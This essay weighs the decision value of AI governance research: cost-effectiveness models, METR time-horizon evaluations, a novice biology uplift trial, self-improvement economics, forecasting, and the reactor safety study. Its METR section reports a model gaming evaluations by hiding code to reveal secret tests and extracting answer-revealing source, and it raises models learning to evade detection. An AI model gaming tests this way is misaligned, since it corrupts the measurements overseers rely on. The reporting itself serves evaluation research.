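Surveys can help researchers find interventions and rank them. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities invited 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance to take its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and 107 replied. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a single project. In global health, the equivalent might be a cheaper malaria vaccine.

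Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 such goals, and suggested others. One stated purpose of the survey was to broaden the range of options that people can easily consider. In a discussion of the survey, someone exploring the field called the list a valuable compilation of ideas. One of its makers replied that it probably had some odd omissions, because ChatGPT and other events had opened up new possibilities for policy since it was made.

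A more basic limitation of using the survey as a ranking is that it measures approval. A person may feel equally positive about funding two goals even if one costs a hundred times as much as the other or already has all the money it can use, so a funder would still have to work out the effect per dollar.

Widespread agreement makes interventions harder to compare. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues) reports overwhelming support among 51 experts for many safety practices, including pre-release risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. A regulator writing minimum standards can use that result directly, because she can require all of these practices. But it doesn't help a foundation that can afford to develop only one of them decide which to fund.

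### Counting years of research

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, commissioned models to compare programmes that bring people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes their unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them).

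The modellers adjust everything else to this standard. They count an hour of a professor's time as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or a doctoral student's as a tenth of one. For each participant they add up, over a 60-year career,

type of researcher × ability × hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI.

They do this with and without the programme, and the difference is the benefit. These are some of their estimates:

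| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship with some AI safety content | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Undergraduate safety course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in AI systems | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
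| Conference social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

On these figures, a party does about 6,000 times as much good per dollar as a fellowship, mainly because it costs about $15 a head, compared with roughly $200 for the workshop and $300 for the prize, and because many of the guests are professors. But nobody can spend a million dollars on the party. The 29,000 is an average for one small event, and a second party at the same conference would mostly attract the same people. The modellers note that social events scale badly, and they don't conclude that the Center should drop its other programs.

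The estimated benefits also depend on guesses about small shifts in what people research. For the prize, the modellers assumed that half of the competing scientists, professors and doctoral students would have been working on the topic anyway, and that the contest would permanently move 2% of their research towards it. If the true figure is 1%, the long-term benefit is half as large. The modellers based these numbers on the beliefs of people who had run such programmes and the Center's own ratings of each topic's relevance. One reader complained of having no sense of where the beliefs came from, and the modellers agreed that surveying participants before and after a programme would be better.

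Timing may matter most for the choice between students and professionals. In the models, research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, on the grounds that early work shapes a young field. A year of research today is then worth six years of research eight years from now, which is roughly when a student about to start the third year of university would finish a doctorate. If better AI systems instead make safety research 20% more valuable each year, a year of research today is worth less than a quarter of a year of research eight years from now. The value of training a student is about 25 times as high under the second assumption as under the first.

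A person's time discount depends largely on when she expects AGI, so a pathway study could settle this choice even if it didn't cover students. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at FHI, worked on the same problem. According to Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, he argued that we have more leverage over the near future because we can assess it better, while work aimed at distant scenarios might be "completely confused".

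Preparing for an unlikely future can be justified if the work would be effective enough in that future. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and a project aimed at early arrival would be five times as effective in that case as a project aimed at later arrival would be in its own, the first project has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the second 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The factor of five is the doubtful part, since people may overrate their influence over a scenario simply because it resembles the present.

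Cotton-Barratt's colleague Max Dalton built a mathematical model of how money and people produce progress, which could compare strategic with technical research. It suited technical projects better because their results are easier to measure. QARYs have a stronger form of the same bias, since they assign no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. A funder who relied on either model could neglect policy only because nobody had quantified its value.

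### Minutes of video and points of risk

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) tried to start an AI safety counterpart to GiveWell, which ranks global health charities. They multiplied each channel's viewing time by three ratings: how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches what the funder wants people to hear. Then they divided the result by cost, including the market value of the creator's time.

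Good channels scored 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement about 24 after adjusting for its audience. So good videos seem a cheap way to get attention. The differences between channels are less certain. One creator, Michaël Trazzi, replied that the analysis had undercounted his short videos tenfold and overstated his costs threefold, and that his score should be 389 instead of 18. Abramovitch accepted that the data might contain errors but insisted on the higher cost, arguing that unpaid work should be counted. With Trazzi's viewing figures and Abramovitch's cost, the score would be about 120.

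Better data would resolve that dispute, but not the one about ratings. A funder who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give half marks to a video that calls for a pause in AI development, while a funder who wants a pause might give half marks to a video that promotes those careers. The ranking of channels therefore depends on which strategy the funder already thinks is best. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply, argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Abramovitch and Austin also concede that they measured average effects rather than the marginal ones a funder would want.

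A common unit for all interventions would have to be the risk itself. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, published an analysis written some years earlier that estimates the price of one basis point, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in existential risk. For technical AI safety research, he assumed that:

- the whole AI safety community has reduced the risk by between 0.01% and 2%
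- it has between 300 and 10,000 members
- each costs between $70,000 and $150,000 a year
- they have worked for between 3 and 7 years on average.

The result was between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point. If the four inputs are independent and their distributions have the same shape on a logarithmic scale, the risk reduction accounts for about two-thirds of the variance and the size of the community for nearly all the rest. Salaries, the easiest input to check, contribute very little. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, suspected that the community was smaller than he assumed, that its members were newer to the field, and that it had reduced the risk by more. Each of these would lower the cost per basis point, but SoGive also thought the cost per person might be higher.

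NunoSempere also proposed two thresholds. Funders should be eager to pay about $5.4 million to reduce existential risk by one basis point, because at that price the money available for this work could eliminate the risk. They should reject anything above about $3 billion per basis point, because at that price even an enormous worldwide effort would fail. His estimate for safety research ranges from below the lower threshold to not far below the upper one, so funders can't use it to decide whether to pay.

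He warns against confusing what a reduction in risk is worth with what one should pay for it. Good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy excellent ones for under $500. Jones similarly calculates how much a society could reasonably spend on AI risk, but funding every project below that price would waste money that could have gone to cheaper ones.

Costs per basis point are also hard to check by intuition. NunoSempere gives the default settings of a Rethink Priorities model as a 0.6% reduction in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point. Either the settings or the conversion is wrong by a factor of about 80, yet neither price looks absurd.

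Comparisons between similar projects are more robust because the projects share their largest uncertainties. In the Center for AI Safety's models, research stipends produce 2.4 times as many QARYs per dollar as a student group. Nobody knows how much a QARY reduces the risk, but if the amount is the same for both projects, the stipends would also reduce the risk 2.4 times as much per dollar.

Comparing the stipends with a lobbying campaign requires estimating how much research a law is worth, and NunoSempere's wide range suggests that this estimate would be very uncertain. A funder can still work out the break-even point. On the models' figures, $50,000 in stipends buys 17 years of a scientist's work, so she should prefer a $50,000 campaign only if she thinks its expected effect is worth more than that.

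## Judging measurements, trials and forecasts as strategic evidence

Many of the numbers in these comparisons are guesses about things researchers could check, such as how fast AI is improving or how much it would help someone who wants to do harm. Several teams have tried to check them with tests of AI systems, a randomised trial, an economic model and panels of forecasters. A funder can't rank these studies by rigour alone, because a rough survey that reaches a minister the week before she makes a decision may be more useful than a careful trial that answers a question no decision depends on.

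She can ask five questions about any study:

1. Which decision does it inform?
2. Which result would change that decision?
3. Could the study detect that result if it were true?
4. How long will the answer stay valid?
5. Who would act on it?

This list is original to this reference. The first two questions come from the conditions for information to have positive value. The others are about whether the study can find the decisive result, and whether somebody with the power to act will see it before it goes out of date. A bad enough answer to any one question makes a study worthless for that decision, even if the other answers are good.

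### How long a task AI can finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which METR uses to measure AI progress. An AI system's horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best systems' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

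METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI system then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In the form that METR (2026) analysed in March, the chance of success is

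p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, a system succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks. To succeed four times out of five, it needs tasks of about 70 minutes. Anyone deciding whether to trust it with work where mistakes are expensive should therefore look at the shorter figure.

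The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the system can work alone. Those people are new to the project, so they are slower than people who know it well. Near the horizon, the system's chance of success varies from task to task rather than being about even on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks are technical ones that a computer can score. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

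Horizons can help in deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a wide range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range was consistent with METR's judgement that the model was a low-risk step beyond its predecessors, so a more precise estimate would probably have added little.

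In June 2026 the same method did not give a reliable estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how METR counted cheating attempts. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

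| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and leaving it out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust and warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In January, METR (2026) had already expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

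Whether the scoring of cheating matters depends on the decision. Suppose a company has promised to tighten its security once a model's time horizon passes some threshold. If the threshold is 4 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol has passed it however cheating is scored. If it is 20 hours, the company can get either answer by choosing how to score cheating. A company using such a threshold should fix the scoring rule before it sees the results, and have someone close the loopholes that allowed the cheating and rerun the affected tasks.

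METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. But it based this judgment on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the horizon contributed very little.

The cheating may have been more useful evidence than the time horizon. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported open misbehaviour, because a company that does so is more likely to catch something worse. But METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator therefore can't distinguish a model that behaves well from one that hides its misbehaviour by counting incidents. METR says that ruling out hidden misbehaviour would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

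Horizons were also sensitive to the analysis, even leaving cheating aside. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR uses only its private tasks, mostly because the model did unusually well on a few public ones. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. In another test, METR edited the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

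Such errors matter less to someone who wants to know roughly when a capability will arrive. If horizons double every seven months, the difference between 7 and 12 hours is about five months of progress. A government planning for the next decade can tolerate an error of that size, but a company deciding whether to release a particular model may not be able to.

Forecasts based on these trends can go out of date quickly. One group measures a related horizon, for problems that models solve without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the group predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, it estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's next flagship was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The model was close to the limit of what the group's tasks could measure.

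METR can't stop a release, so OpenAI would have had to act on any bad result from METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR ran those tests under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. METR therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

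### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

AI systems now beat experts on many written questions about biology, which has raised fears that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Answering questions is different from getting an experiment to work, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory.

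The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

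The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting novices' chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

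Other results tended to favour AI. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the stage. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main result turned out imprecise, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

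An official can still learn something from the main outcome. Suppose she began by thinking it equally likely that AI makes no difference or doubles a novice's odds. A split of four successes to five is about two and a half times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds, so her credence in a doubling should fall from 50% to about 30%. The better results on other tasks would raise it part of the way back.

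Whether 30% is low enough depends on her rule for acting. In July 2025, while the trial was still running, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could operate a computer for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which meant adding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

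A precautionary rule changes which results are worth funding. Under such a rule, a company keeps its safeguards until someone rules out the danger. A clear finding that AI helps novices would change nothing, because the safeguards are already in place, and only a firmly reassuring result could lead the company to remove them. The same finding would change the behaviour of a company that adds safeguards only after someone proves that a model is dangerous.

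Firm reassurance would require a much larger trial than that of Hong and colleagues, which had about 76 people in each group. On a rough calculation, if 6.6% of people succeed with or without AI, researchers would need about 600 in each group to have a 90% chance of ruling out, at 95% confidence, that AI doubles the success rate.

A smaller trial may still be enough to change an official's decision if she is already close to changing it. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit, and going without them costs 20 if AI doubles a novice's odds. Then she should keep them as long as her credence in a doubling is above 5%. If she started at 50%, the trial leaves her at 30% and she still keeps them. If she started at 8%, it takes her down to about 3% and she can drop them.

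Reassuring results go out of date faster than alarming ones. If AI from 2025 had clearly helped novices, newer models without safeguards would probably help them at least as much. But a finding that it didn't help is weak evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because people are getting better at using AI. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph for it to examine.

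A company with a precautionary rule therefore needs the kind of result that is most expensive to produce and goes out of date soonest. It may do better to pay for stronger safeguards, or for tests that researchers can repeat cheaply with each new model. The trial did at least have a way to reach people who could act on it, because one of its funders, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, had a representative on the advisory board.

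### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Scenarios such as *AI 2027* assume that AI will speed up AI research so much that progress accelerates by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked what would have to be true for this to continue even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their simplest calibrated model, the condition is

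r × s × c > 1.

Here c is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient, s is how much each gain in capability adds to research effort, and r is how much the extra effort eventually improves algorithms further. The three numbers are multiplied because each effect leads to the next in a loop. If a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

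Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate c at about 6.5 on that scale. So s has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

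To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, researchers couldn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that it makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold, which would require about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

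Their conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The threefold estimate for algorithms covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Their survey of the evidence includes an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. With that number and the same growth in research inputs, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below 9%. The conclusion still holds if AI has only doubled productivity, as Kokotajlo guesses it has for programmers at AI companies, because that is about 4% a point, below the 7% threshold. Whether the loop is already strong enough therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress and AI's effect on productivity, and nobody outside the companies knows either well.

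The 9% is also an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on the gain from the next point. If productivity had risen from two to four times its original level over just the last four points, the current gain would be nearly 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the returns are probably rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months is hard to interpret. It suggests that AI has become much more valuable to researchers, which would raise s. It may also mean that research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower r.

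The most useful part of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues may be its list of what to measure. They found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research. They ask companies to publish this figure, their spending on staff and experiments, the computing power used for recent models, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Companies could also give randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and computing power. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

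Watching the speed of progress isn't a good substitute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a separate model from the same month, implies that the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid without the loop being self-amplifying. In the same model, companies that share improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single company is. A regulator who checked companies one at a time could find each of them below the threshold and miss that the field as a whole was above it.

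It is less clear what anyone should do when the product passes 1. Cunningham and colleagues point out that acceleration would leave less time to put safeguards in place, so a funder might move money from training students to funding people who can work now. But they also show how a self-sustaining phase could end quickly, for example if AI improves one part of the training process until another part limits progress. The phase could also be confined to tasks that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. A government that wants to use the threshold as an alarm still has to decide what the alarm should trigger and how often it can tolerate a false alarm.

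### What experts expect

When nobody can measure something directly, a decision-maker can ask people who have thought about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts repeatedly so that researchers can compare the experts' forecasts with what happens.

In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, and superforecasters gave 2047. Under the Institute's demanding definition, AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A funder deciding whether to train students would choose differently if she expected AGI in 2030 rather than 2050. But she must decide long before she can check the date, so she has to rely on how well the same people forecast nearer events.

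Forecasters' record on AI progress so far is poor. Josh Rosenberg, the Institute's chief executive, says he has been underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters, who often underestimate how well AI will do on tests. But the forecasters who predicted the results of the laboratory trial made the opposite mistake. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, and it made no detectable difference. Forecasters may underestimate what AI can do on tests and overestimate how much it helps people, in which case moving all their dates earlier would make some forecasts worse.

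Rosenberg would rather identify the experts worth trusting, and the Institute is using the panel to look for them. It will need to test the experts it picks on new questions. If 300 people guessed at random on ten yes-or-no questions, about three would get at least nine right. They would look like excellent forecasters, but they would probably get only about half of the next ten right.

### Whether forecasting deserves its funding

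A former number-one forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argues in *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that charitable funders should stop funding forecasting. The critic estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, have spent nearly $100 million on it. Tens of millions went to the Forecasting Research Institute. For comparison, the critic cites hundreds of millions of hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, and sees no similar record of forecasts improving decisions.

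The critic also thinks that people start with a tool they enjoy using and look for problems it might solve, when they should start with a problem. Forecasting is fun and lets people be right when others are wrong, so they can easily mistake it for useful work. The critic argues that if forecasts were valuable, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but much of the money has gone to platforms and software.

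Rosenberg replied in the comments under the post that forecasts have informed AI companies' safety policies and US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. In one public example, forecasters in the Institute's 2022 tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and progress on those tests did not explain why people disagreed about the risk. According to Rosenberg, this helped persuade Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to fund better tests.

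He also rejects the comparison with hens and malaria. He thinks forecasting is more like the work of think tanks or Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread among many users and hard to count. Since governments and philanthropists spend billions on AI policy, he thinks it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out what is likely to happen.

Several readers were not satisfied. One said that showing that forecasts influenced a policy isn't enough, because the influence might have been harmful. Another feared such harm, since superforecasters tend to think extinction from AI is very unlikely and companies might have relaxed their policies on that advice. The critic added that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will probably overrate it. Rosenberg had disclosed his position at the start of his reply, and he accepts that the Institute should compete for money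 with other work on AI.

Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science, suggested estimating the benefits. She could think of organisations that are interested in forecasts and together spend over $100 billion a year, though she expects most of them to do nothing substantial with the forecasts. With invented numbers, if forecasts inform 1% of $100 billion, redirect 5% of that, and the redirected money does 20% more good, the gain is worth $10 million a year. Spending $100 million would then take ten years to justify, or one year if forecasts inform 10%. The critic distrusts sums that multiply a small percentage by a large amount, with good reason here, because nobody has published real figures for any of these percentages.

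A good forecast works through someone else's decision, so the critic asks too much in wanting results as visible as a hen out of its cage. But the critic can fairly ask which decision the forecast affected and what the person would have done without it. The funding of better tests comes close to answering both questions, because the funder, the finding and the change in spending can all be identified, although nobody has shown how much the finding contributed. For the confidential cases, an independent reviewer could examine the evidence and publish a verdict without the details. The Institute already shares some of that evidence with its own funders, but other donors have no way to check it.

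The case for more funding seems strongest where a decision-maker has asked for a forecast of what each of her options would achieve, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of cyberattacks. Rosenberg says that decision-makers often find these conditional forecasts the most helpful, and that prediction markets are bad at producing them. They are also hard to score, because the decision-maker will choose one option and never see what the others would have achieved.

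The table applies the five questions to the main studies. It lists METR's two evaluations separately because the same method was much more useful for one decision than for the other.

| Study | Decision it informs | Result that would change it | Could the study detect that result? | How long the answer lasts | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Whether the model is a low-risk release | A horizon far above earlier models' | Yes, despite a range of 75 to 350 minutes | Until a much more capable model appears | OpenAI |
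| Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether the model could automate AI research | A horizon of weeks or more | No; estimates run from 11.3 to over 270 hours | Months at most | OpenAI, which also had to approve the report |
| Laboratory trial | Whether AI models need biological safeguards | Clear help for novices, or firm reassurance under a precautionary rule | A tripling of the odds probably, a doubling probably not; too small for firm reassurance | A reassuring result expires with the next models | AI companies and regulators |
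| Feedback model | Whether to prepare for self-sustaining acceleration | A gain of about 15% in research productivity per index point | Not without data that companies keep private | Until research practices change, perhaps months | Companies could publish the data; no one has agreed what to do at the threshold |
| Expert panel | How to divide money between early and late arrival of AGI | A median date years earlier or later | Unclear, given the poor record on AI progress | Until the next survey | Funders, governments and people choosing careers |

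## What earlier strategic studies changed

Most of the studies in that table are too recent to have changed much. Even for older studies, whose readers have already made their decisions, nobody can see what those readers would have decided without the study. Rozendal and colleagues concede that a strategy project is hard to value even after it ends, because its consequences are difficult to trace. Rozendal added in a comment that a company can check its strategy against its profits, while people who work on existential risk have no such feedback.

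Asking whether a study changed a decision is a reasonable test, but it is unreliable for a single study. Suppose the funder plans to pay for programme A and commissions a team that is right 80% of the time. There is a 44% chance that the team reports abrupt progress and she funds A as planned. She would then tell an evaluator that the study had changed nothing, although it was worth 0.12 points when she commissioned it. The evaluator should worry more if five such studies in a row change nothing, since the chance of that is under 2%.

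Hindsight also favours lucky predictions. Suppose 20 teams each pick five possible causes of a future accident at random from the same list of 50, which includes the real cause. There is an 88% chance that at least one team picks the real cause. If people remember only the successful teams, they will mistake random guessing for foresight.

Muehlhauser's 2012 post on strategic research gave a study of nuclear reactor safety as its example of successful analysis. The study, led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had anticipated features of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A commenter objected that Muehlhauser had chosen the study in hindsight, knowing it had succeeded. Whether that objection is fair depends on what Rasmussen's team claimed, what people did with those claims before the accident, and how accurate rival estimates were.

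### The reactor safety study

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the study began largely as public relations. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 it published an estimate that a major accident could kill 3,400 people, and an unpublished update in the 1960s raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000. Neither estimate included a credible probability of such an accident, and officials hoped the new study would show the public how unlikely one was.

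Stephen Hanauer, one of the Commission's advisers, was less confident. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wrote. Rasmussen had not yet done much of the analysis when he gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. They then let him go ahead with the full study in May 1973.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, published the final report, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), in 1975. About 60 people had worked on it over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. Their main innovation was to combine fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes and supplies the probability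 for each branch.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain pipe breaks once in every 1,000 years of reactor operation. If the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, the two failures occur together once in 100,000 years of operation. Analysts can estimate the 1 in 100 from records of pump failures, valve failures and operators' mistakes, even if the whole cooling system has never failed.

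A common cause, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, can disable several systems at once. If one event both breaks the pipe and disables the cooling once in 10,000 reactor-years, the two failures are eleven times as likely to occur together as we would calculate by multiplying their separate probabilities.

Rasmussen's team used these methods to examine thousands of possible accidents. They put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. They expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant, and estimated that only about 1 in 170 would kill more than ten people soon afterwards.

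The core-melt estimate surprised officials, Wellock explains, because they had grown used to thinking of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. The ranking of causes was also a surprise, since most of the risk came from apparently minor events, such as small leaks, human errors and failures with a common cause, rather than the dramatic failures that regulators designed for. In the team's table for pressurised-water reactors, holes between half an inch and two inches wide add several times as much to the chance of a melt as the largest breaks do. For boiling-water reactors, nearly all of the chance comes from "transients", disturbances such as losing outside power that require the reactor to shut down.

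The executive summary emphasized the total instead. It compared reactors with other dangers and concluded that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 or more Americans, roughly once in a million years. It gave the uncertainty in the probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, and in 1977 the regulator appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that they could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the stated uncertainty was too small.

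The reviewers found some errors that made the risk look larger and others that probably made it look smaller. Rasmussen's team had overstated the risk by ignoring operators' ability to improvise during an accident. It had also handled failures with a common cause badly, which probably understated the risk, and the reviewers weren't convinced that fires and earthquakes mattered as little as the team claimed. The calculations were so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to check them.

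Lewis and colleagues still judged the method sound, and they criticised the regulator for making too little use of the ranking. In September 1978, six months before the accident, they reported that transients, small leaks and human errors were important sources of risk, but that neither the research staff nor the regulatory staff had adjusted their priorities enough.

On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the review. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the study's methods to compare the importance of accident sequences, where the sequences were similar enough and the data were adequate. They could also use the study's estimates to compare alternative designs, but not as the main basis for a decision.

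The regulator officially kept the ranking and dropped the total, but the distinction was easy to miss. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* told viewers that the government had withdrawn its endorsement of a report claiming minimal risks. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, a history on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, Wellock quotes a former official's recollection that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

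On 28 March a routine disturbance shut down a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error, the three sources of risk that Lewis and colleagues had named.

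Rasmussen's team had identified the right kinds of failure, which would have been enough for a regulator to act on, but they had not predicted this exact accident. In their table of the most important sequences for pressurised-water reactors, those with a stuck relief valve also include a failure of the reactor's shutdown system, which worked at Three Mile Island.

### Why the ranking was more useful than the total

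The accident made the total look too low. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years by 1975 and, with 50 or more plants operating after that, roughly 400 by March 1979. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt by then would have been 2%. At five times that rate, the edge of the team's stated uncertainty, it would have been about 10%, and at 1 in 1,000 it would have been 33%.

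A single accident can't establish the true rate, but it should have moved people towards the higher figures. The nuclear industry had argued for lower ones. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on reviews by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), concluded that the study's estimates were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by less than a factor of four.

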